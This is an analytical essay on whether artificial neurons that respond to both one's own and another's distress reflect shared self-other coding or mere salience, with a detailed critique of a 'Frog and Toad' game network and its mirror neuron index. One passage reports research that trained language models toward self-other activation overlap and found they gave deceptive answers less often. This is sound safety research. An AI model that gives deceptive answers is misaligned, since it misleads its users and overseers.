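# Telling shared self-other coding apart from generic salience in neuron activation indices

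## What a response to both self and other could mean

Some neurons in animal brains, and some artificial neurons in computer programs, become active both when the individual whose behaviour they help to control is in trouble and when another individual is. The best-known examples are mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal does or undergoes something and when it observes the same in another. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a review of the neuroscience, gives the example of a monkey's mirror neuron, which may fire when the monkey picks up a peanut and again when it watches someone else pick one up. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in artificial neural networks, and some have taken it for the beginnings of empathy.

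If a single neuron responds to both "I am in trouble" and "you are in trouble", we can conclude less about it than we might expect, because several quite different mechanisms produce the same pair of responses. This is easiest to see in an artificial network, where every step is arithmetic.

### What a unit computes

A unit is one artificial neuron in a network or, by extension, one recorded cell in a brain. An artificial unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights. An input with a large positive weight pushes the result up strongly; an input with a negative weight pushes it down. Many networks then apply the ReLU rule (short for rectified linear unit), under which a negative sum becomes zero. What comes out is the unit's activation. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant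 b,

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

For a brain cell, the activation is its firing rate.

An invented game has two players, me and you. "Me" is the player whose moves the network chooses. Unit A receives one input per player, 1 if that player is in trouble and 0 if not. Both weights are 0.3 and the constant is 0. Unit A's activation is 0 when neither player is in trouble, 0.3 when only I am, 0.3 when only you are, and 0.6 when we both are.

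Unit B receives a number for each player, 1 if the player is walking and 4 if the player is in trouble. Both its weights are 0.1 and the constant is −0.2. With two walkers, the sum is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0. With one player in trouble, whichever it is, the sum is 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3, and with both in trouble it is 0.6. These four situations are not enough to tell the two units apart.

Then one player starts to dance, and the game's designer happens to have given dancing the code 5. Unit A stays at 0. Unit B goes to 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is more than it ever gave for one player's trouble. Unit B was tracking large numbers all along. (If one player leaves the game and the code drops to 0 while the other walks, B's sum is −0.1, and the ReLU rule turns that into 0.)

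### Seven ways to get the same double response

Such units are interesting because they may reflect shared self-other coding, in which one internal variable represents a specific state whether self or other is in it, and later processing uses the variable that way. For example, a woman with diabetes may recognise low blood sugar in herself and in a friend. In either case she gets orange juice, then drinks it or gives it to her friend. She doesn't get the juice when either of them sprains an ankle.

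However, much else happens alongside distress. *The Anatomy of Suffering* (Zaki, Wager and colleagues, 2016) lists ten ingredients of the moment when you hit your hand with a hammer, including the location and intensity of the pain, its unpleasantness, high arousal, a shift of attention to the hand and a plan to rub it. Most of these also occur without pain. A unit that responds both when you hit your hand and when your friend hits theirs might therefore track any ingredient the two events share.

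A unit that responds to both self and other might track negative valence. Valence is how good or bad a state is, and a unit that codes shared negative valence responds to anything bad that happens to anyone, such as one's own parking fine, a friend's failed exam or the smell of sour milk. Or the unit might track arousal, the intensity of a state regardless of whether it is good or bad. It would then respond both when a car skids and when the home team scores in the last minute. Zaki and colleagues used this difference to predict that a brain marker of negative feeling would respond to disgusting pictures and lost money as well as to pain, and that a marker of arousal would respond to all of those and also to maths problems and winning money.

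Researchers who study human empathy disagree about what a shared response to self and other means. *Imaging empathy and prosocial emotions* (Lamm, Rütgen and Wagner, 2019) notes that researchers have often interpreted shared activation as shared representation, and calls that inference far from straightforward. It leaves open whether an observer shares pain in particular or aversive feeling in general.

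Novelty is how rare or unexpected an input is. A unit that tracks novelty responds to unfamiliar inputs, whether harmful or harmless, and responds less as they become familiar. Trouble is usually rarer than calm for both self and other, so such a unit will respond to trouble for either one. How much novelty contributes in brains is unclear. *Understanding Activation Patterns in Shared Circuits*, a review of brain circuits that respond to self and other, lists some studies in which novelty drove the activity and others in which the observer's expertise in the action did.

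Unit B tracked input magnitude, which is the size of the numbers fed to a unit or, for a brain, the strength of the physical stimulus. A sound-level meter, for example, gives a high reading for both a scream and a brass band because both are loud. Arousal, novelty and input magnitude together make up generic salience, a response to anything that stands out, regardless of its content.

It is easier to overlook the possibility that a unit responds to both my trouble and yours because both call for the same move, and its activation tracks that upcoming move. Similarly, a car's brake lights come on both when the driver's own tyre bursts and when there is a crash ahead, because the driver brakes in both cases. This possibility is particularly worth checking for in a network that has learned only to choose moves, because such training favours units that group situations by the move they call for.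 *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) described a small game-playing network in which four units responded to both players' distress. All four fed a later unit whose only positive connection led to a leap, a move that gets the leaping player past rough ground.

A response to both self and other could also come from two separate codes that a coarse measurement mixes. Brain scanners have this problem because each voxel, or point in the image, averages over many cells. If one population responds to the self and a neighbouring one to the other, the voxel will respond to both. Recording from a single unit avoids this averaging but leaves a related problem. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes polysemantic units, which respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as a visual unit that responds strongly to parts of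 cats and parts of cars. One unit could likewise respond to my trouble and to yours as two unrelated things, with later layers using other units to tell them apart.

More than one reading can be true at once, since a unit's response may be part arousal and part something more specific. Zaki and colleagues would drop the yes-or-no question about pain and ask which components the two experiences share.

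### Why responding to both is not enough

If a fire alarm has one bell and a detector in each of two flats, the bell must ring for fires in both flats to stand for "fire" regardless of whose flat is burning. But ringing for both is not sufficient, because the same bell also rings for burnt toast, shower steam and the caretaker's test button in either flat. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) raises a more basic doubt with the example of smoke, which is a good indicator of fire because fire causes it, but does not represent fire in any meaningful way.

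The internal variable can be spread across several units, so shared coding does not strictly require a single unit that responds to both self and other. Suppose one unit responds only to my trouble, another only to yours, and a later part of the network works with their sum. The sum responds to both of us, though neither unit does. Trained networks commonly spread their variables out like this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, both matching or both mismatched. Researchers could not match the steps of the expected algorithm to particular groups of units. They succeeded after rotating the space of activations, which amounts to reading weighted sums of units instead of individual units. A search through single units can therefore miss shared coding, as well as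 report it where it does not exist.

### Response, information and use

Discussions of units that respond to both self and other often conflate three claims: that the unit responds in both cases, that it carries the same information in both, and that the network uses that information in the same way in both. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, similarly distinguishes between internal states that merely carry information, states that hold it in a usable form, and states that the system uses.

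The claim that a unit responds to both self and other is the easiest to establish. It requires the unit's average activation when the self is in trouble, its average when the other is, and a baseline that both exceed. A co-activation index measures this, and the Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index (CMNI), which Wyrick introduced, averages such a measure over all the units of a saved network. These averages cannot establish what a unit represents. Baker and colleagues gave the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Judged by correlation alone, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a piece of texture, all at once. By the same standard, a unit that responds to both players' trouble fits all seven readings.

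The claim about information requires more than a response to both self and other. The same rule must let us infer the state from the activation, whoever is in that state. A unit's activation could rise with the severity of my trouble but go to one fixed level for any trouble of yours. It would then respond to both but carry different information about each. The usual tool for testing this is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from activations; neuroscientists call it a decoder. In an example from *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a probe might learn to predict from a language model's activations whether each word is a noun or a verb. If a probe trained on cases of my trouble also works on cases of yours, that supports the claim about information, but generic salience could produce the same result. As Baker and colleagues stressed, successful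 decoding shows only that the information is present in an accessible form, so the rest of the system may not use it.

Testing whether the system ignores the response requires an intervention such as ablation, in which researchers remove an activation or hold it at a fixed value and measure how behaviour changes. *H-Probes* (2026) reports an ablation based on a probe. The researchers located the directions in a language model's activations that carried hierarchical structure, set the activations along those directions to zero, and measured how much the accuracy of the model's answers changed.

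A network could use the information "in the same way" for self and other while behaving differently in each case, so identical behaviour is the wrong test. The woman with the orange juice does different things depending on whose blood sugar is low, and both make sense. If one variable in a network similarly led to self-protection in one case and to helping in the other, that would be better evidence of shared coding than the same action in both cases, which preparation of that action would explain just as well.

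*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adds a condition from the philosophy of representation, that it must be possible for the variable to be wrong. We could test this by switching on the supposed "trouble" variable while the other player is well. The network should start helping the other player anyway.

Even showing that a response has a causal role may not settle what it represents. Baker and colleagues gave the example of the frog's optic tectum, a visual area of the brain that responds to moving dark spots and drives the snap at prey. Biologists have known this for decades and still debate exactly what the tectum represents. Intervening on a "distress" unit would leave the same uncertainty if the experimenter had not ruled out arousal or input magnitude.

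### What hangs on the difference

Units that respond to both self and other are already used as evidence for claims about AI. Wyrick described "empathy-like circuits" in the game-playing network and said one of them provides a functional basis for affective empathy, or feeling what another feels. Wyrick also acknowledged that the network has no agency, identity or awareness of others. If its units track input magnitude or the next move, they don't support the comparison with empathy, however well the network plays.

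Other researchers have built training methods around overlap. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to produce more similar activations for prompts about themselves and prompts about someone else, and found that the models then gave deceptive answers less often. The drop in deception holds whatever the activations mean, but the explanation in terms of self and other is easier to challenge. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), which was partly inspired by this work, objects that the method rests mainly on intuition and depends on correctly identifying which activations represent the self and which the other.

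## The Frog and Toad network and its mirror neuron index

The CMNI study began as a master's dissertation that Wyrick submitted to the University of Bath in December 2024. Its networks have a few dozen units each, and the study lists the average activation of every unit in one layer of one network, so readers can check much of the argument with a calculator.

### The game

Two characters called Frog and Toad travel along a strip of ground 32 squares long. Each has four moves. A hop takes the character one square forward and earns a point. A jump may catch a fly overhead, which restores up to four units of energy. A leap covers five squares, enough to clear a patch of rough ground, and uses one unit of energy. Helping uses one unit of the helper's energy and gives the partner two, with a one-in-four chance that the partner also leaps forward.

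Rough ground drains energy. A player who runs out is stuck and can only jump for flies or wait for help. The strip scrolls forward only while both players keep moving, so if Toad gets stuck, Frog soon has to stop too. Wyrick uses this loss of energy as a stand-in for distress.

The network receives each moment of the game as a list of 100 numbers. The first 32 describe the ground, with 1 for solid and 2 for rough. The next 32 show where the players are and what they are doing: 0 is an empty square, 4 is Frog hopping, 5 is Toad hopping, 6 is a jump, 7 is a leap, 8 is help, and 9 is distress for either player. Another 32 mark the flies. The last four hold energy levels, scores and positions, but Wyrick standardised these or set them to zero for training. When they were set to zero, only a 9 among the players' numbers indicated distress.

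When both players are hopping, the network receives a 4 and a 5. If Frog gets into trouble, it receives a 9 and a 5, and if Toad does, a 4 and a 9. The 9 is the same in both cases, so only the other number identifies who is in trouble. (The 9 is also the largest number the game uses for a player, so a unit that only tracked input magnitude would respond to it too.) When both players are in trouble, the network receives two 9s, with nothing to tell them apart. Wyrick compares this case to the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it.

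### How the networks learned

Wyrick ran the game with random moves to produce about six million different states, and wrote a rule that gave each state an approximately best move for Frog. Wyrick then used supervised learning to train the networks to reproduce those moves. With reinforcement learning, the networks would instead have learned from the results of their own play. Wyrick thought the same patterns would plausibly appear that way too, but judged the extra computing unnecessary.

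Frog is the "self" only in the sense that the correct answers were Frog's moves. No network ran out of energy or waited for help. States with Frog in trouble and states with Toad in trouble were both given to the network as lists of numbers, each paired with a correct answer.

Each network had one to three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) with 5 to 50 ReLU units in each, and four output units, one for each move. Wyrick tried 50 configurations, varying the number of layers, the number of units, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the dropout rate (how often training switches units off at random, to discourage memorising). The program saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after every epoch (one pass through the training data), which produced more than 3,500 checkpoints.

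Most of the detailed results come from a single checkpoint. This network had two hidden layers of 17 units and had trained for 70 epochs. On 100,000 test states it chose the correct move 92.1% of the time. It was perfect on jumps and right on about 96% of the states that called for help, but on only about 57% of those that called for a leap. (Those last two figures take the rows of the published table of errors as the correct moves. The caption calls them the predicted moves, but the row totals match the mix of correct answers that Wyrick put into the test set.)

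### The index

To calculate the CMNI, take the average activation μ of each unit n over many states in three conditions: neither player in distress, only Frog, and only Toad. Then find the two increases over the calm baseline:

Frog increase = μ(only Frog in distress) − μ(neither)

Toad increase = μ(only Toad in distress) − μ(neither)

The unit's score is the smaller of the two:

score(n) = min(Frog increase, Toad increase)

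The CMNI of a checkpoint is the sum of these scores divided by the number of units N:

CMNI = (score(1) + score(2) + … + score(N)) / N

The fourth unit in the first hidden layer, which Wyrick calls L1N3 because the numbering starts at zero, has an average activation of 0.00471 when neither player is in distress, 0.04827 when Frog is and 0.03987 when Toad is. The increase is 0.04827 − 0.00471 = 0.04356 for Frog and 0.03987 − 0.00471 = 0.03516 for Toad. The unit's score is the smaller increase, 0.03516.

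Here are seven of the seventeen first-layer units. The averages are Wyrick's, and the last column applies the formula to them.

| Unit | Neither in distress | Only Frog | Only Toad | Both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1N3 | 0.00471 | 0.04827 | 0.03987 | 0.10065 | 0.03516 |
| L1N7 | 0.00270 | 0.05432 | 0.03930 | 0.12933 | 0.03660 |
| L1N12 | 0.02022 | 0.06299 | 0.03550 | 0.10880 | 0.01528 |
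| L1N13 | 0.01653 | 0.05898 | 0.03298 | 0.10155 | 0.01645 |
| L1N9 | 0.02035 | 0.01283 | 0.07424 | 0.01121 | −0.00752 |
| L1N11 | 0.03000 | 0.03451 | 0.09562 | 0.03632 | 0.00451 |
| L1N0 | 0.04241 | 0.04540 | 0.03790 | 0.03471 | −0.00451 |

Taking the smaller of the two increases is a sensible choice. L1N11 rises by 0.066 for Toad but by less than 0.005 for Frog, so its score is near zero. If the score were the average, L1N11 would be level with L1N3, even though it hardly responds to Frog.

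### Four candidate units

Wyrick identified L1N3, L1N7, L1N12 and L1N13 as candidate mirror neurons. All four respond to both players' distress, but some more evenly than others. The activations of L1N12 and L1N13 rise more than two and a half times as much for Frog as for Toad, while L1N3's increases for the two players are fairly close.

A second table repeats the four units' averages and adds their variances, but its Frog figures differ. The average for L1N7 is 0.0437 instead of 0.05432, and for L1N3 it is 0.0424 instead of 0.04827. The figures for the other three conditions agree. The discrepancy doesn't change the four units' scores, because the Toad increase is the smaller one on either set of figures.

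The activations also vary a lot around their averages. When Toad is in distress, L1N3's activation has a mean of 0.040 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of about 0.037. Since a ReLU unit's activation can't go below zero, a spread that large means L1N3 is nearly inactive in many of those states.

Wyrick emphasized the condition in which both players are in distress. In that condition, L1N3 rises to 21 times its calm average and L1N7 to 47 times. The dissertation takes this as a sign that the units have developed shared representations for situations where the network cannot tell self from other. But the ratios are large partly because the calm averages are very small. L1N12 reaches a higher activation than L1N3 in the same condition, yet its ratio is only about five because its baseline is higher.

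Still, the joint response is larger than the two separate increases added together. Adding them would give 0.083 for L1N3 and 0.091 for L1N7, but the observed averages are 0.101 and 0.129. An ordinary ReLU unit can produce this without any special handling of uncertainty. Suppose a unit's summed input is −0.05 in calm states and each player's trouble adds 0.08. The activation is 0.03 with one player in trouble and 0.11 with both, more than three times as much, because the first 0.05 of added input only brings the sum up to zero. L1N3 and L1N7 are almost inactive in calm states, as expected of a unit whose sum is below zero there.

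### Three proposed circuits

Wyrick next followed the positive weights from these units to the second hidden layer and on to the moves, and described three circuits.

The first runs through the second-layer unit L2N0, which receives a weight of about 0.035 from each of the four candidates and passes its signal to the leap. Wyrick called this a self-preservation circuit, in which anyone's distress triggers a move to get Frog out of danger. This reading fits the game's rules badly. If a 9 means that a player has run out of energy, as the rules suggest, a Frog in distress cannot leap, because leaping uses energy. The strength of the circuit is also unclear. The weights into L2N0 are seven to eight standard deviations above the background according to the text, but only about 1.5 according to the accompanying table, which compares them with all the weights between the two layers.

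The second circuit runs through L2N7 to the help move. Its positive inputs come from L1N9 and L1N11, the units that respond mainly to Toad's distress. Wyrick called it tactical help because it needs no mirroring. But L2N7 detects distress poorly, with an average activation of 0.0105 when Toad is in distress and 0.0089 when nobody is.

The argument about empathy rests mostly on the third circuit. This circuit also leads to help, through L2N1, and combines input from the candidates L1N3, L1N12 and L1N13 with input from L1N9 and L1N11, which distinguish the players. Wyrick interprets this as the network helping Toad "by processing another's state as if it were its own".

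We can estimate each input's contribution from the published weights. When Toad becomes distressed, L1N3's activation rises by 0.03516, and its weight into L2N1 is 0.0549, so it adds 0.03516 × 0.0549 ≈ 0.0019 to L2N1's sum. Including L1N12 and L1N13 brings the candidates' total to about 0.0024. L1N9 adds 0.05389 × 0.0870 ≈ 0.0047, and L1N11 adds another 0.0020. About three-quarters of the positive push towards helping Toad therefore comes from units that respond to Toad in particular.

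L2N1's own activation also rises more when Toad is in distress (by 0.0068) than when Frog is (by 0.0005). The third circuit's candidate neurons do contribute to helping, but the circuit looks more like a detector of Toad's distress with some mirrored input than a single state shared between the players.

Wyrick also suggested that the circuits had formed in line with Hebbian learning, the principle that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. But the networks had no Hebbian rule and were trained with backpropagation, the standard method, which adjusted each weight to reduce the error in the chosen move.

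### Where the index comes from

The dissertation lists the total score and the index for ten checkpoints, five with a high CMNI and five with a low one. Dividing the total by the index gives the number of units averaged. The highest checkpoint has two hidden layers of 11 units, a total of 0.31917 and an index of 0.01228, so its average covers 0.31917 / 0.01228 ≈ 26 units, four more than the hidden layers contain. The extra four must be the output units, and the other nine checkpoints also fit only when the output units are counted.

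It is strange to count an output unit as a mirror neuron, because its activation represents the network's preference for a move. If the activation rises in both distress conditions, that shows only that the preference for that move is stronger in both.

The detailed checkpoint shows how much this could matter. Its reported CMNI is 0.005372, and with 17 + 17 + 4 = 38 units the total score must be about 0.204. Wyrick does not give the first layer's share, but it can be worked out from the published averages. The seventeen first-layer scores add up to about 0.036, with five positive scores totalling 0.108 and twelve negative ones. The formula as written includes the negative scores, but the text requires a mirror-like unit to respond positively to both players, so the program may have dropped them. The first layer leaves about four-fifths of the total unaccounted for if negative scores count,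 and nearly half if they don't.

The rest has to come from the second hidden layer or the outputs. Wyrick gives averages for three second-layer units, and their scores are 0.0020, 0.0005 and −0.0043. If negative scores count and the outputs contribute nothing, the other fourteen units in that layer would need to average about 0.012, six times the score of L2N0, which the dissertation presents as the main hub for distress signals. That seems unlikely, so the four outputs are the more probable source.

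The output layer uses softmax, a function that turns the four preferences into probabilities that add up to 1. Because that total is fixed, the four Frog changes add up to zero, and so do the four Toad changes. Adding up the smaller change from each Frog-Toad pair therefore gives zero or less. The outputs could raise the index only if the program dropped negative scores or read the preferences before softmax. It is unclear from the dissertation whether it did either, so much of this network's "mirror neuron index" may measure a change in its choice of moves.

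### The same behaviour with a different index

More generally, the CMNI depends on the magnitude of a network's activations, which is partly arbitrary in a ReLU network.

A hidden unit has activation a = max(0, w·x + b), where w·x is the weighted sum of its inputs and b is a constant. Multiplying its incoming weights and b by a positive number c changes the activation to max(0, c(w·x + b)) = c·a. Dividing each outgoing weight v by c then gives the next layer (v/c) × (c·a) = v·a, as before, so the network makes the same move in every state. But the unit's average activation is now c times as large in all conditions, and so are its Frog increase, its Toad increase and its score.

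This property of ReLU networks is well known. Pal and Rai (2026) set out the same rule in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, which deals with estimating a network's uncertainty. They point out that a quantity that changes when the function does not is a property of the particular weights, not of what the network has learned. A similar difficulty arose earlier in research on why networks generalise to new data. One idea was that networks that generalise well sit in "flat" regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that rewriting a network's parameters can make a flat region sharp, or a sharp one flat, without altering any prediction.

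In the detailed checkpoint, multiplying the first hidden layer's incoming weights and constants by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises the layer's total score from 0.036 to 0.36. The CMNI of the whole network rises from 0.0054 to about 0.0139, higher than that of any checkpoint in Wyrick's list. Using one-tenth instead of 10 lowers the index to about 0.0045, below the 0.005 that Wyrick used to pick out promising checkpoints. Neither change affects how the network plays. Dropping the negative scores changes the exact figures, but the index still exceeds that of every listed checkpoint in the first case and falls below 0.005 in the second.

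Nobody rescaled the published networks like this, and networks that share a training recipe may end up with roughly comparable scales. But in this network, the weights from the candidates into L2N0 are about 0.035, while L2N0's weight to the leap is 9.62, about 275 times as large. If training had produced the same behaviour with weights closer in size, L2N0 would have had much larger activations and a much higher score.

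The index also depends on units that do nothing. Adding 38 units with all their weights at zero to the detailed network halves its CMNI, again without changing any of its moves. One of Wyrick's main conclusions is that mirror patterns need a network of the right size, because an oversized one memorises situations instead of reusing a shared representation. That may be true, but the index will tend to favour small networks anyway because it divides by the number of units.

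Dividing each unit's score by the standard deviation of its activation in calm states fixes the scale problem. Rescaling a unit by c multiplies both the score and the standard deviation by c, so their ratio stays the same. With the published variances, L1N7 then scores about 3.2 and L1N3 about 2.6, while L1N13 and L1N12 score only 0.6 and 0.5. This leaves two strong candidates instead of four, though both could still be responding to generic salience.

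### The early peak

Wyrick plotted the index over the course of training and found that it rises sharply once a network becomes reasonably competent, when its validation loss (its error on states held back from training) falls below roughly 0.06. The index then declines steadily as the loss keeps falling. Wyrick concluded that mirror patterns are richest at an early stage, when the network has to be as flexible as possible and relies on shared representations.

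Another explanation is that the network gets better at telling the players apart. A stuck Frog should jump for a fly, whereas a stuck Toad may need help, so a network that treats the two alike will make mistakes. As training removes those mistakes, fewer units should respond alike to both. If that is right, the early overlap was at least partly a confusion between the players that training reduced. Alternatively, the activations may simply have changed in size as the weights changed. Computing a scale-corrected index on the same saved checkpoints would show whether the decline is real.

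Under either explanation, the decline fits poorly with the claim that mirror patterns support cooperation, because the networks that best match the correct moves, including help, have a lower index than they had earlier.

The ten listed checkpoints are inconclusive. Wyrick described the low group as lacking mirror activity "despite similar training conditions", but the two groups differ in several ways. Every network in the low group was worse at the task than those in the high group, with validation losses of 0.077 to 0.081 compared with 0.054 to 0.059. Four of the five networks in the low group also have three hidden layers, while none in the high group do.

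Wyrick proposed that the probability of mirror patterns appearing is proportional to the product of two factors. "Neural economy" covers the balance between input complexity, network size and error. The "self/other relation" covers how much the players depend on each other and how hard it is to tell them apart. Wyrick acknowledges in the dissertation that neither factor has a definite formula yet. The dissertation reports no results from a version of the game in which Frog could get ahead without Toad, which would be the obvious test of whether dependence matters.

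### Caveats and missing checks

Wyrick acknowledges that the CMNI "remains untested in broader contexts", that the statistics need outside validation and comparison across models, and that energy loss is only a proxy for distress. Wyrick defends the proxy by noting that energy loss produces the network's highest average activations and acts through some of its strongest weights. This shows that the number 9 has a large effect on the network, but not that the network represents it as distress.

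The conclusion mentions a successful replication in transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and suggests that the findings may therefore scale up, but it gives no data for this. Settling the questions about negative scores and output units requires the datasets and code for the Frog and Toad experiments, which are available from Wyrick on reasonable request.

The study lacks three checks. First, it reports no index for an untrained network. The program saved its first checkpoint after a full epoch, and the highest CMNI in the published list comes from a network saved at that point, so we can't tell how much of that score was already present with random weights. Second, the study doesn't report how the candidates respond to a striking event that isn't distress, although its six million states must include many in which a player is leaping or helping. Third, Wyrick did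 not switch off L1N3, or any other candidate, to see whether Frog would stop helping.

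## Control conditions that separate distress from input size, novelty and arousal

### A unit that only adds

Distress raises Frog's number from 4 to 9 and Toad's from 5 to 9, so a unit that only adds the players' numbers will respond to either player's distress.

A ReLU unit could have a weight of 0.01 on each of the 32 inputs that show the players, and a constant of −0.11. Empty squares would add nothing to the sum.

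| Who is in distress | Players' numbers | Sum before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0.09 − 0.11 = −0.02 | 0 |
| Only Frog | 9 + 5 = 14 | 0.14 − 0.11 = 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Only Toad | 4 + 9 = 13 | 0.13 − 0.11 = 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Both | 9 + 9 = 18 | 0.18 − 0.11 = 0.07 | 0.07 |

The Frog increase is 0.03 and the Toad increase is 0.02, so the unit's mirror score is 0.02. That is higher than the scores of two of the four candidate mirror neurons, L1N12 (about 0.015) and L1N13 (about 0.016). The unit also responds more to double distress (0.07) than to the two single cases combined (0.05), which Wyrick took as a sign of shared representations. But the unit does not represent distress. When Frog is helping and Toad is hopping, the numbers are 8 and 5, which also add up to 13, and the activation is 0.02, the same as for Toad's distress. Two leaping players (7 + 7) produce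 the same activation as Frog's distress.

The four candidates are in the first hidden layer, so they work directly on weighted sums of these numbers. A unit there cannot treat 9 as a separate category, because an 8 on a positively weighted square contributes eight-ninths as much as a 9. A well-placed threshold might make the unit respond to the 9 but not the 8, but if the unit has the same weight on every square, no threshold can separate 4 + 9 from 8 + 5.

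This is a known problem with coding categories as numbers. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the example of coding elliptical galaxies as 0, spirals as 1 and irregular galaxies as 2, which implies that spirals lie between the other two. Later layers can often correct for this. *Neural Dual Bounds* (2026), which uses neural networks to speed up calculations in probabilistic models, also codes categories as single numbers and reports no visible loss of performance, apparently because the hidden layers compensate. So the Frog and Toad network as a whole may treat distress as a category even if its first-layer units only add up their inputs.

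### Checking the adding unit against the published averages

An adding unit makes a definite prediction about double distress. Between Toad's distress and Frog's, the players' total rises by one point, from 13 to 14, so the difference between the unit's two averages shows what one point is worth. Double distress brings the total to 18, which is four points above Frog's distress:

predicted average for both = Frog average + 4 × (Frog average − Toad average)

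For L1N3 this gives 0.04827 + 4 × (0.04827 − 0.03987) ≈ 0.082. The calm total of 9 is four points below Toad's distress, so by the same reasoning the calm average should be the Toad average minus 4 × (Frog average − Toad average), or zero if that is negative.

| Unit | Both, predicted | Both, observed | Neither, predicted | Neither, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1N3 | 0.082 | 0.101 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
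| L1N7 | 0.114 | 0.129 | 0 | 0.003 |
| L1N12 | 0.173 | 0.109 | 0 | 0.020 |
| L1N13 | 0.163 | 0.102 | 0 | 0.017 |

The adding account fits L1N3 and L1N7 fairly well and L1N12 and L1N13 badly. A unit's activation varies a lot from state to state, but averaging over that variation can explain misses in only one direction. ReLU cuts off negative sums and keeps positive ones, so variation raises an adding unit's average most where the total is low. This shrinks the visible difference between 13 and 14 and makes the formula's prediction for double distress too low. If the variation is similar in all conditions, an adding unit can exceed the prediction but can't fall short of it. L1N3 and L1N7 exceed it, while L1N12 and L1N13 fall short by more than a third.

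The good fits depend on which of Wyrick's two tables gives the correct Frog averages, because the formula multiplies any error in the Frog average by five. With the lower Frog averages from the second table, the predictions for double distress drop to about 0.052 for L1N3 and 0.061 for L1N7, roughly half of what Wyrick observed. The predicted calm averages rise to 0.030 and 0.022, many times too high. With these figures, none of the four candidates is a simple adding unit.

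The calculation also assumes that a player who isn't in distress is hopping, but Wyrick generated the states with random moves, which also include jumping (6), leaping (7) and helping (8). If the four moves were equally common among these players, the average totals for Frog's and Toad's distress would be 15.5 and 15.25, only a quarter of a point apart, and the prediction for L1N3 would be about 0.13 instead of 0.08. Wyrick doesn't report the mix of moves, or whether the program rescaled the players' numbers before training. Multiplying all the numbers by the same factor wouldn't change the prediction, but standardising each square separately would.

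Not all the units weight every square equally. As the players' total goes from 9 to 13, 14 and 18, L1N9's average rises from 0.020 to 0.074 and then falls to 0.013 and 0.011. A unit that added up the squares with equal weights could not do this, so L1N9 must depend on something besides the total, perhaps where the players stand. If so, the network may have some information about which player is which even when both show a 9, and Wyrick's "veil of ignorance" hides less than it seems to.

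A looser adding account lets Frog's and Toad's distress add different amounts to a unit's sum. If the calm sum is the only one below zero, the joint response exceeds the total of the two single responses by exactly the calm sum's distance below zero. That distance would have to be about 0.013 for L1N3, about 0.036 for L1N7, and about 0.010 for each of the other two units. This account can fit any unit whose joint response is larger than the two single responses combined, so fitting these four is weak evidence for it. The fit does show that the large joint response can't distinguish the two readings, because the added amounts could come from big numbers or from a real concept of trouble.

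Real neurons can behave in a similar way. A faint sound makes a goldfish more likely to flee from a visual threat, a response triggered by a neuron called the Mauthner cell. *Audiovisual integration in the Mauthner cell enhances escape probability* reproduced this effect with a model neuron that only combined the two inputs and fired at a threshold. The effect disappeared when one stimulus was strong enough to reach the threshold alone.

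### What else changes with distress

Input magnitude is the easiest confound to calculate, but other things also change with distress in this game, including the ground. Rough squares drain energy, so states with a stuck player probably contain more of them. Each rough square is coded as 2 and each solid one as 1, so for a unit that weighted ground and players equally, four extra rough squares would add as much as Toad's distress does. To separate these effects, an experimenter can take a calm state, change Frog's 4 to a 9, leave the other 99 numbers alone, and measure how far each candidate moves. The experimenter can then restore the 4 and make some of the ground rough instead.

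Another possible confound is how often distress occurs. These networks have no memory from one state to the next, so they can't get used to a repeated event as an animal does, but unfamiliar inputs can still produce unusually high activations. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) tested a network trained to classify photographs on pictures from categories outside its training. In the last hidden layer, average activations were nearly equal across units for familiar categories, but for unfamiliar ones they varied widely and some were very high. Random noise had a similar effect. Capping activations at the 90th percentile for familiar pictures reduced the share of unfamiliar pictures that passed as familiar from 58% to 31%.

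This may apply only partly to Frog and Toad. Sun and colleagues found a weaker difference in early layers, where the four candidates are. Their pictures were also new to their network, whereas the Frog and Toad network's training data included distress. Distress may not be rare, because leaping and helping both use energy, and players who move at random could get stuck quite often. But double distress is probably the least common of the four conditions, and it produces the candidates' highest activations, so it would be worth counting how often each state occurs.

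Distress also changes the correct move. In many calm states Frog should hop, but Frog should jump when in distress and may need to help when Toad is in distress. Hopping is wrong in both cases, so a unit that discourages hopping would respond to both, while a unit that prepares one particular move would not obviously do so. L2N0, the second-layer unit that collects input from all four candidates, could be discouraging hopping, since its weights to hop, jump and help are all negative, between −3.3 and −4.6.

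### Building the missing conditions

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a test of whether language models give in when users disagree with them. Its general method for such problems is to hold everything else fixed and "build the arm the original design leaves out". Wyrick's design pairs distress with a large number and calm with smaller ones, so the missing arms are distress with a small number and calm with a large one.

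*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses simple algebra to show why these conditions matter even if a measure detects distress perfectly. Suppose T is 1 when someone is in distress and 0 otherwise, and N is 1 when the input is large and 0 otherwise. A pure score would be T, and a score contaminated by input size might be T + 0.5N. The contaminated score is at least 1 with distress and at most 0.5 without it, so both scores separate distress from calm perfectly. They can be told apart only by changing N while T stays the same.

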